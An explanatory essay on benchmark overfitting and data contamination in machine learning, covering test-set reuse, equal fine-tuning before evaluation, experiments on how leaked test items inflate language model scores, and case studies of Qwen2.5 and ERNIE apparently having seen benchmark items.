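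Recht and colleagues think the scores fell mainly because the new images were harder. They recorded how often crowd workers selected each image as an example of its class. On a set made from the images workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. On the main new set, which matched the original selection rates as closely as possible, it was 11.8 points lower. So small choices in building a test can change scores a great deal.

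This explanation is incomplete, because workers selected the images in the main new set 73% of the time and the original images 71% of the time, so by that measure the new images were no harder. Recht and colleagues also acknowledged that reuse might have inflated all the old scores by a similar amount, which would have left the rankings unchanged.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's records allow a cleaner comparison. The site normally splits each contest's test items at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the contest, but the private scores decide the winners. Since both parts come from the same pool, harder items should not cause a systematic gap between the two scores. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions,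 each with at least 1,000 submissions.

They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy. In 33 of these, public and private accuracy followed each other closely. In the other, where the task was to recognise surfaces from a robot's data, the public and private test data were not comparable random samples.

The researchers then examined the top 10% of submissions, which had probably adapted most to the public items. In the four largest contests, the gaps were at most about one point. Two smaller contests had larger gaps, but one used recordings from just seven people and the other had only 90 public test items.

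The worst-case formula allows far more overfitting than occurred. One of the four large contests, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and 3,171 public items. The square root of k/n is then greater than 1, so the formula places no limit on overfitting. But the top submissions generally did slightly better on the private part than on the public one. The contest is not quite a fair test of the formula, because many people made the submissions and no single competitor could use all the scores as the attacker does.

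Some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues found more large gaps than random splits should produce, especially among the top submissions, although their calculation did not account for the similarity between many entries. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies automated tuning, in which software searches for the settings that give a model its best score. It reports no harmful overfitting to the tuning data in about 60% of runs and some in the other 40%.

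### Why there was so little overfitting

Researchers may have been using something like the Ladder algorithm without knowing it. Blum and Hardt point out that people who check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best, and ignore smaller differences, are in effect running their algorithm.

Another explanation is that the models were too similar for reuse of the test set to cause much overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models agreed in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. Testing a thousand similar models gives fewer chances of a lucky fit than testing a thousand lists of random answers. The attack also works best on yes/no questions, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that reuse does less harm when there are many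 classes.

None of this explains why the order survived when the test became harder. Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model in which each classifier j has a single level of skill, sⱼ, and the difficulty of the images varies around an average μ with variance σ². The classifier's accuracy is

Φ( (sⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A harder test has a higher μ, so every accuracy falls, but the more skilled classifier still comes out ahead. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration and not as the true explanation.

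### Rankings that combine many tests

These findings concern image classifiers and competition entries from 2019 and earlier, most of them built for one task. Language models can attempt almost any task, so leaderboards often combine many tests into a single ranking. Hardt warns in his Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay that these rankings are less stable, because adding a weak model can change the order of the top models.

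Suppose a leaderboard sorts models by their average rank on five tests. Model A beats model B on three tests and loses on two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then a weaker model, C, joins. It comes last on the three tests that A won and second on the other two, behind B and ahead of A. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

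Grading is another difficulty. As models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers increasingly use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with a small number of human labels. But according to Hardt, when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

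### Unequal exposure among language models

Language models pose a more basic problem for the defence of rankings. In the ImageNet era, researchers usually trained competing designs on the same images, so a ranking compared the designs on equal terms. Language model developers each choose their own training data, so some models may have trained on many more of the test items than others.

In the earlier example, a model that can solve 60% of fresh tasks scores 76% because 200 of the benchmark's 500 items were in its training data. A stronger model that can solve 70% of fresh tasks would score 82% with the same exposure. Both scores are too high, but the order is correct. If only the weaker model has seen the 200 items, it scores 76% and the stronger model scores 70%, which reverses the order. In terms of Recht and colleagues' formula, exposure adds a different amount to each model's skill,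 and the total determines the ranking.

Hardt himself writes that the validity of rankings is threatened when some models have trained more than others on data similar to the test task, and that a worse model may have "crammed better for the test". His concern covers training on similar data as well as on leaked test items.

In Cursor's experiment on SWE-bench Multilingual, four of the six models kept their places when they had no access to the known fixes, while Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 swapped third and last place. The experiment addressed fixes that models had looked up during the test, but adjusting for questions seen in training can also reverse a ranking. To correct for unequal exposure, Hardt proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

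## The view that preparing models for a test is fair if all are prepared alike

Hardt's proposal is based on the assumption that practising for a test is not cheating. A student who practises algebra before an algebra exam gets better at algebra, and nobody objects to her mark. The mark misleads only if someone compares it with that of a student who never practised and concludes that the first student has more talent. On this view, developers may prepare their models for benchmarks, but comparing a prepared model with an unprepared one is a mistake.

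Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare training models for a test task to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics. Mexico City, the host, lies 2,340 metres above sea level, so runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it.

### The test task and the test set

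Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues define "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of a benchmark's tasks during training. For example, a developer who knows that a famous benchmark is multiple-choice might add thousands of multiple-choice questions from other sources to its training data. This counts as training on the test task even if the model never sees a question from the benchmark. The researchers regard training on the test set, which means training on the benchmark's own questions, as malpractice.

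Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP Neo included instruction data (requests paired with good responses) in the first large training run. The developer of StableLM 2 rewrote some of its training text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the mix of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 by comparing the benchmark results of different mixes. This method can favour text that resembles the tests even if nobody adds practice questions on purpose.

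Training on the test task covers more than benchmaxxing, because it can improve a model's general ability as well as its score. Experiments are needed to find out whether training on questions that resemble those in the test has this effect.

Researchers disagree about which kinds of test preparation are acceptable. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts training on a benchmark's practice questions, or on the wording of its prompts, as leakage. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats both contamination and "biased overtraining" on a task as cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task acceptable or at least unavoidable. They doubt that anyone can effectively detect or forbid it, so they want evaluators to correct for it.

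### The lead of newer models

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They focused on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step math problems.

Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so a fair comparison between old and new models has to allow for compute. The researchers estimated each model's compute C as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. They then fitted the formula

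A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where A is the model's accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Scores start to rise above chance at the point c, and α is how steeply they rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

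The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and tested them again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 examples from two collections of mathematics problems. The newer models' lead disappeared on both tests. On MMLU, θ was −0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already had similar practice.

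In an invented example, a test has 200 mathematics problems, and an older and a newer model can each work out 120 of them. The newer model has practised on similar problems and states its answers in the form the scoring code accepts, so it scores 60%. The older model gets the form wrong on 20 of the problems it has worked out, so it scores 50%. An evaluator then trains both models on the same practice problems, none of them from the test. The older model learns to state its answers in the right form, and each model learns to solve 8 more problems. Both now score 128 out of 200, or 64%, and the 10-point lead is gone. If the newer model had led because it could solve 20 problems that the older one couldn't, and that this practice doesn't teach, it would have kept its lead.

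### Checks on the result

Scores still rose with training compute after fine-tuning, so the lead did not disappear because fine-tuning had made all the models alike. To test the correction on a lead whose cause they knew, the researchers also fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice material. The copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had led the older ones. When the researchers then gave both groups further practice, that lead disappeared too.

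Leaked questions could also explain the newer models' lead. To test this, the researchers used two more multiple-choice tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. In the usual version of these tests, the prompt contains only the question, and the model's answer is the one of four options to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The newer models had no significant lead in this version. But when the researchers listed the options and asked the models to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models were well ahead on the same questions. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both versions.

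When the researchers did the reverse and removed the answer options from MMLU, the newer models lost their lead. They had apparently scored higher mainly because they were better at multiple-choice tests, not because they knew more.

Equal preparation also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. Before equal preparation, the Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than the Pythia models, which all scored no better than chance. Afterwards, the Qwen 1.5, Pythia and Llama 2 models all followed much the same trend.

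After the correction, the researchers measured only a sixth as much improvement since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of training compute. But their measure leaves out the compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but it used a similar amount of training compute because it trained on far more text. The two performed about equally well, and the smaller model takes much less compute to run.

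The correction's effect varied on harder benchmarks. The newer models' lead disappeared on GPQA and on MuSR, a reasoning test. The creators of a Hugging Face leaderboard had chosen both tests partly because they considered them free of contamination, so avoiding leaked questions had not made the comparison fair. On MMLU Pro and the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, the lead shrank by only 19% and 33%, respectively, and remained significant.

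The researchers suspect that the practice material was a poor match for MMLU Pro, which gives ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. This supports their explanation only weakly, since most of the lead was still there, and some of it may reflect a real improvement.

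### Sudden jumps in ability

Researchers call an ability emergent if models perform at around chance level up to a certain size and then improve sharply. Such jumps matter because they cannot be predicted from tests on small models. On MMLU, the older models began to improve at about 10²² arithmetic operations in training, roughly the scale of the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. After training on 64,000 practice examples, they began to improve at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the scale of the Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

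The trend also became more regular. A straight-line relationship between accuracy and the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before the practice and 95% afterwards.

Part of the reason may be that small models handle the multiple-choice format badly. They strongly tend to choose option A, which can hide what they know. Other researchers had attributed such jumps to scoring that marks each answer right or wrong. But on MMLU the jump remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used a smoother measure based on the probabilities that models assigned to the answers.

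### Agreement between benchmarks

If different amounts of practice distort rankings, equal practice should make different benchmarks rank models more similarly. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. After equal preparation, the average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, that means two benchmarks put about 88% of model pairs in the same order, on average, up from 76%.

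Fine-tuning might have created this agreement by erasing real differences between models. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too recent to be in its training data. For base models, the results before fine-tuning closely matched the benchmark rankings after it, with an average τ of 0.78. The rankings therefore seem to reflect something the base models already had. The match was much weaker for models trained to follow instructions, at 0.51.

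A different method of preparation gave similar results. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) first taught a model the format through reinforcement learning on only one question with a known answer. The model then answered each test question many times and received a reward whenever an answer matched its most common answer to that question, so this stage didn't use the correct answers. To check that the models hadn't just adapted to those particular questions, Wang and Heckel prepared models on half of a mathematics test and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half.

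Wang and Heckel applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. These versions led the original by an average of 27 points in published results, but the lead almost disappeared after equal preparation. The published figures came from several papers, so differences between evaluation harnesses may explain part of the 27-point gap. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept an advantage. It was trained on the answers of a stronger model, which Wang and Heckel think can improve reasoning beyond what familiarity with the task explains.

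### Hill-climbing with internal checks

Developers can also defend preparation without requiring that all models be prepared alike. Engineers need some measure of whether a change has improved a model, and public benchmarks provide one. Hill-climbing, which means making many changes and keeping those that raise a score, is ordinary engineering. Developers can argue that it does little harm if they also run stricter internal tests and reject changes that raise only the public scores.

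Researchers describe some of this preparation openly. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the researchers use a simple program to estimate how closely each document in a large collection resembles benchmark questions. By default, they then train on only the best-matching tenth of the text.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check for reused questions that compared all 1,535 of the team's training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can catch copied questions, but it can't show whether a model with a higher score is also better at other work.

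Results on other benchmarks can help show that, as they did when Poolside's staff grew suspicious of their model's score on SWE-bench Pro. They help less if developers draw inspiration for training tasks from benchmarks in general, as Ilya Sutskever suspects.

Outsiders cannot verify a developer's internal tests because they can't see the questions, how strict the marking is or which results the developer ignored. Publishing the tests would let others check them, but the questions could then leak into training data. Even a secret test can become less reliable if engineers use it to choose between hundreds of versions of a model, because they may overfit to it, as competitors can to a public leaderboard.

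### Objections to equal preparation

An evaluator needs to be able to fine-tune models to prepare them equally. That requires either the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some commercial providers don't make this easy, and they blame the providers, but that doesn't help a buyer compare those providers' models. The evidence also comes from fairly small models, with at most 70 billion parameters in the first study and 14 billion in the second. Neither study tested agents on long tasks.

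Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time on it, compared with 400 on the tests. In a trial with one small model, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as much computation as a direct test, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as much. But their method doesn't suit tasks such as programming, where the most common answer is a poor guide to the correct one.

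Giving every model the same practice material may not prepare them equally. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on four different sets of 1,000 examples, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the set. An evaluator's choice of material could therefore favour some models over others. A developer may also have better practice material than the evaluator. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues admit that this advantage could be hard to correct for, because their method assumes every model ends up with enough practice that more would make no difference.

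Even a perfect correction would measure a model's potential, not its performance as released. In Wang and Heckel's test of medical diagnosis, Gemma-3-1B was right in 21.9% of cases before preparation and 42.3% after it. A hospital that used the model as released would get the lower figure. Guanhua Zhang accepts this distinction in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), recommending ordinary leaderboards for finding the model that works best immediately and equal preparation for finding the one that adapts best to new data.

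Equal preparation can remove an unwanted advantage, such as skill at multiple-choice tests in a benchmark meant to measure knowledge. But even a fair ranking is of little use to a buyer if success at the benchmark's task has little to do with the work they need done. The agreement that Zhang and colleagues found partly answers this objection, since it suggests that a ranking on one task carries over to others. However, most of their 24 benchmarks were multiple-choice, so their results don't establish that the rankings carry over to practical work.

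## How much seen test questions raise a score

The effect of leakage on a score depends on how many items leaked and how much better the model does on them. Suppose a share c of a benchmark's items was in the training data. The model gets a fraction a of the unseen items right and a fraction r of the leaked ones. Its score is then

(1 − c)a + cr.

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of unseen questions (a), 20% of the test questions have leaked into its training data (c), and it correctly answers 100% of the leaked ones (r). It scores 68%, which is 8 points too high. In general, the leak inflates the score by c(r − a). If training on the leaked questions doesn't help the model answer them, r equals a and the leak adds nothing. A model that can already answer 90% of unseen questions gains at most 2 points from the same leak, so a leak that all models share tends to narrow the gap between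 strong and weak ones.

The formula assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the rest. Anyone with access to the training data can estimate c by searching it for test items, but estimating r takes an experiment. Developers' estimates of the total effect have varied widely. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues point out in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) that Meta estimated contamination could have raised Llama 3's HellaSwag score by up to 14 points, while OpenAI concluded that it had very little effect overall on GPT-4's results.

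### Repetition and model size

Bordt and colleagues measured r by training language models from scratch and mixing test questions into the training text. They used seven multiple-choice benchmarks, held back 10,000 questions, and inserted others 4 to 144 times each at random points. Every model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla found most efficient.

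| Parameters | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the leaked test questions in the training data raised accuracy by 6 points in the smallest model and by almost 16 in the largest. The larger models had also trained on more text, so the leaked questions made up a smaller share of their training data. When all the models trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised accuracy by 5 points in the smallest and 20 in the largest.

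r can be far below 100%. If 20% of a benchmark had leaked four times, the largest model's score would rise by about 3 points, compared with nearly 10 if it got every leaked item right. In preliminary trials, a single copy often made a difference of only one or two points, which was within the margin of error.

### Long written answers

A faint memory of a multiple-choice question can be enough for a model to pick the right option, but writing out a solution requires remembering much more. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies they jumped almost to the maximum. A hundred copies is about 140 million tokens,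 or 2% of the largest model's training data, far more than stray web pages would normally supply.

The models had memorised the text. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell to almost zero, the level of models that had never seen the test. But models this small can't do competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show how memorisation and skill combine in a larger model.

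A long solution is harder to recite than a short one, because the model can go wrong at every token. If it had a 99% chance of continuing correctly at each token, it would complete a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. In practice the chance improves as the solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token t, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, roughly follows

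E + A·t^(−α).

If E is above zero, the probability of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is close to zero and α is above 1, the loss shrinks so quickly that the probability levels off, and the model can recite even very long solutions.

How much a leak raises a score also depends on the temperature used in testing, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. For the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by about 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. Models with little or no exposure lost much less, so the same leak can inflate a score a great deal at one temperature and hardly at all at another.

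### Answers that skill can't supply

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) built a test in which ability could not help. Each of 2,048 tasks contains a database query or a short Python program with one value missing. The model sees a code and four candidate values, and a private list determines which value belongs to the code. Nothing in the task reveals the answer, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

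Singh then trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. The first learned the answers to half the tasks, and the second learned the answers to the other half. Singh tested both on every task, so each task had results with and without exposure. This rules out the possibility that the leaked tasks were just easier.

| Model | Type of task | Without exposure | With exposure | Gain in points |
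|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database query | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database query | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 |

All four gains were statistically significant but small, considering that the adapters had been trained on each answer 64 times, in two formats. If 20% of a benchmark leaked with effects of this size, the whole score would rise by 0.6 to 2.1 points. The figures shouldn't be used as a general correction, though. Singh ran Gemma at a temperature of 1.8 on the database tasks and 0.7 on the Python tasks, so the tasks may not explain the difference between its two results. Each adapter also had only one training run, and the exposure came during fine-tuning, which may affect a model differently from a stray copy in a huge web collection.

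Rewording the questions left the gain almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points. Changing the names of tables and data fields still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, rewording had removed the whole advantage. The results probably differ because Singh kept the code the same in every version, so the model only had to connect it with a value. A leaked fact, such as the name of a function that hidden tests require, may therefore remain useful after an evaluator rewrites the question around it.

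### What later training erases

A model can also forget test items that it saw early in training. Bordt and colleagues gave their smallest model the leaked questions soon after training began, then continued training on new text. After about 12 billion more tokens, five times the Chinchilla amount for a model of that size, even the leaked questions it had seen 144 times gave it no advantage over unseen ones. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, the advantage on leaked questions stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

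The timing of the copies also matters. Questions spread evenly through training had the greatest effect, even greater than those that came mostly near the end. Questions that came mostly near the beginning had the least effect.

The researchers then showed a half-trained version of a larger model, OLMo-7B, four benchmarks four times each, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued normal training for 13% of what remained, 87% of the gain had disappeared. A gain of about 2 points remained on two of the benchmarks, with no significant gain on the other two. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the main forgetting result in a separate training run.

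Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step of training. An update made at step t₁ has by step t₂ shrunk to a fraction

(1 − γλ)^(t₂ − t₁)

of its original size, where γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. (In real training γ changes over time, so the fraction is a product of many slightly different factors.) With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. They call the method heuristic, and for Llama they had to assume the value of λ.

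Most recent models train on many times the Chinchilla amount of text, so a few copies of a benchmark seen early in training may raise a base model's score very little. But nearly all the models people use have gone through post-training, and Bordt and colleagues did not test models after that stage.

### What post-training brings back

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four small Qwen and Gemma models on 25 billion more tokens, once with leaked test items and once without. The leaked version had five copies of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and MBPP, a test of short Python programs, within the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated models' scores rose sharply at that point and then fell back, until they no longer differed consistently from those of the clean models.

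The researchers next gave both versions the same post-training, using only the benchmarks' official practice questions, and the difference returned. The contaminated model led by more than 2 points in all but one of the reported comparisons, and its largest lead was about 4. So the earlier training had hidden the leaked material without erasing it, and a test of the base model would have missed the problem.

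The effect of contamination also depended on the post-training method. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, the contaminated models gained an advantage only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSMPlus and HumanEval, which had not leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim take this as a sign that some of what the models learned from the leak was generally useful. HumanEval is better evidence for this than GSMPlus, which consists of edited GSM8K questions, so remembering the originals could help.

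In apparent conflict with this, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models that had seen more than 10 copies of the MATH test became worse at predicting its solutions after fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems. The number of copies may explain the difference. Five copies leave a weak memory that practice can bring out, while a tiny model that has memorised the whole test can forget much of it when new material overwrites it. The two teams also measured different things, since Kocyigit and Yildirim compared contaminated models with clean ones after the same practice.

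Test items can also leak into post-training, where less training follows to dilute them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that score inflation in reasoning models came mainly from supervised fine-tuning on test questions. A short run of reinforcement learning on those questions produced scores that were not significantly different from those after a run on clean questions. Further reinforcement learning did not make the models forget the test questions, but it made the leak harder to detect.

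### How Qwen2.5 misled researchers

Leaked questions can distort research as well as rankings. In 2025, several teams reported that reinforcement learning could improve a model's mathematics with very little guidance. Scores on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, rose even with random rewards, which should give a model nothing to learn from. Most of these results came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and the same methods did little for Meta's Llama.

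Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test questions, so in *Reasoning or Memorization?* they gave models the first 60% of each problem and had them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the missing 40% exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, although the prompt never included the full question. Given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general Qwen2.5-7B model supplied the rest of the problem and solved it. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% of the problems exactly and answered 2.4% correctly.

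Given the same 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition, but none from the 2025 competition or from a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the model. If Qwen had only been good at guessing how problems continue, it should have completed some of the newer ones too.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems and repeated the reinforcement learning on those. Rewarding correct answers improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by bringing out memorised answers.

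The evidence that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 is strong, but memory may not explain the whole effect of random rewards, because long sums differ from competition problems in more ways than being new to the model. Some of the effect also came from an unfamiliar format. The base model scored much lower when Wu and colleagues wrapped the questions in the official chat template, and much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it could already reach without the template. In either case, the original experiments had not shown that a model can learn to reason from random rewards.

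### Test items in four base models

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a stricter check than asking a model to complete half a question. Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it several solved examples followed by a new question, and they stop it once it has answered. The researchers let it continue. A base model normally goes on to generate new questions in the same style, but some of the models reproduced other questions and answers from the same test that were not in the prompt.

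The researchers tried this continuation probe on four public base models and 20 benchmarks. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. Capitalization and spacing could differ, but paraphrases did not count. For a programming task, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just any working program.

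| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, are hard to explain unless it trained on the test files. Given one HumanEval task, it wrote the next four in their original order, including the typo "examble". Given a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it produced 15 more, 14 of which matched the test completely. The probe can't show whether Baidu included the files on purpose.

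Exact matches are weaker evidence on WinoGrande, where all four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items. The benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model can produce one sentence from the other. A rate of zero also doesn't prove that the training data was clean, since a model may have been trained on an item without reproducing it in this test.

To estimate how much leaked items raised the models' scores, the researchers calculated an Anti-Hack score. They marked every leaked item wrong in each model's ordinary results and left the total number of items unchanged. The average score over the 20 benchmarks fell from 77.95 to 76.48 for DeepSeek's model, from 79.86 to 78.55 for Tencent's Hy3 and from 80.01 to 75.03 for Xiaomi's MiMo. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first place to last.

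### What the Anti-Hack score measures

Marking every leaked item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved any of them by itself. In the formula, this replaces the score with (1 − c)a, so even a perfect model could score no more than 1 − c. On GSM8K, where 80.1% of the items leaked, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score was 17.21% out of a possible 19.9%. That score mostly reflects how many items leaked and is a poor measure of how well ERNIE can do arithmetic.

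The problem is clear on HumanEval+, which has the same questions as HumanEval but more thorough tests and its own reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced nearly all the questions in both, but it rarely reproduced the HumanEval+ solutions exactly, so only 6.1% of HumanEval+ items counted as leaked. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.66% on HumanEval+ and 3.66% on HumanEval.

ERNIE's score on the undetected items alone can be calculated from the published figures. On GSM8K, these items made up 19.9% of the test, and the ones ERNIE got right made up 17.21% of all items. It therefore solved about 86% of the undetected items, compared with 91.21% of the whole test. The same calculation works for the other benchmarks.

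| Benchmark | Ordinary score | Anti-Hack score | Leaked items right | Undetected items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (6 items) |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |

If ERNIE's accuracy on items not detected as leaked reflects how well it does on unseen ones, leakage would have added about 5 points to its score on GSM8K and 9 on GPQA-Main. That would erase its lead on GPQA-Main, where two of its three rivals scored 50.9% and the other 47.5%. Over all 20 benchmarks, however, ERNIE's average on undetected items is about 84, still the highest of the four models. Its fall from first place to last therefore depends on giving leaked items no credit.

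But the undetected items include some that the model has seen, because the matching rule is so strict. For about 2% of GSM8K, ERNIE reproduced the question without the correct final answer, and these items count as undetected. ERNIE also wrote out long stretches of the tests in order, so it may well have trained on the complete files. In that case, it had seen every item, and the 86% would be too high.

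The accuracy on undetected items could also be too low a baseline. ERNIE may have failed to reproduce some items because they were longer or more unusual, which may also make them harder to solve. Its lower accuracy on undetected items would then partly reflect their difficulty, and the comparison would overstate how much the leak raised its score.

Further analysis of the same results cannot settle this, because they include no questions that ERNIE is known not to have seen. Measuring its ability would require new questions of the same kind, written after its training data was collected. The new questions would also have to be as hard as the old ones, which researchers found difficult to achieve when they rebuilt ImageNet.

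## Whether training on look-alike questions builds real skill

New questions can also show whether a model learns anything from benchmaxxing. A developer can train a model on thousands of school mathematics problems in the style of GSM8K without using any from the test. If the model's GSM8K score then rises, it may have become better at school mathematics in general, or only at the narrow range of problems in GSM8K.

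People who distrust public scores expect most of the gain from training on look-alike questions to disappear on new questions that need the same skill. Hardt's defence of rankings still holds in that case, as long as the models stay in the same order. People who consider such preparation fair expect much of the gain to remain, at least on questions of the same type, because practice also teaches.

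Developers' published scores can't show which of these predictions is right. Google announced Gemini 3 with a table that put it ahead on nineteen benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* points out that models tend to improve on many benchmarks at once, so a single dimension of general capability dominates the data. Either broad skill or training on look-alike questions for all nineteen tests would produce that pattern.

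### GSM1k

The best-known attempt to check a benchmark with new questions is GSM1k, which was designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote more than 1,200 new problems without help from language models, matching GSM8K's number of solution steps and the size of its answers. Human testers solved about as many new problems as old ones in the same time. People who were shown four old problems and a new one picked out the new one about 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

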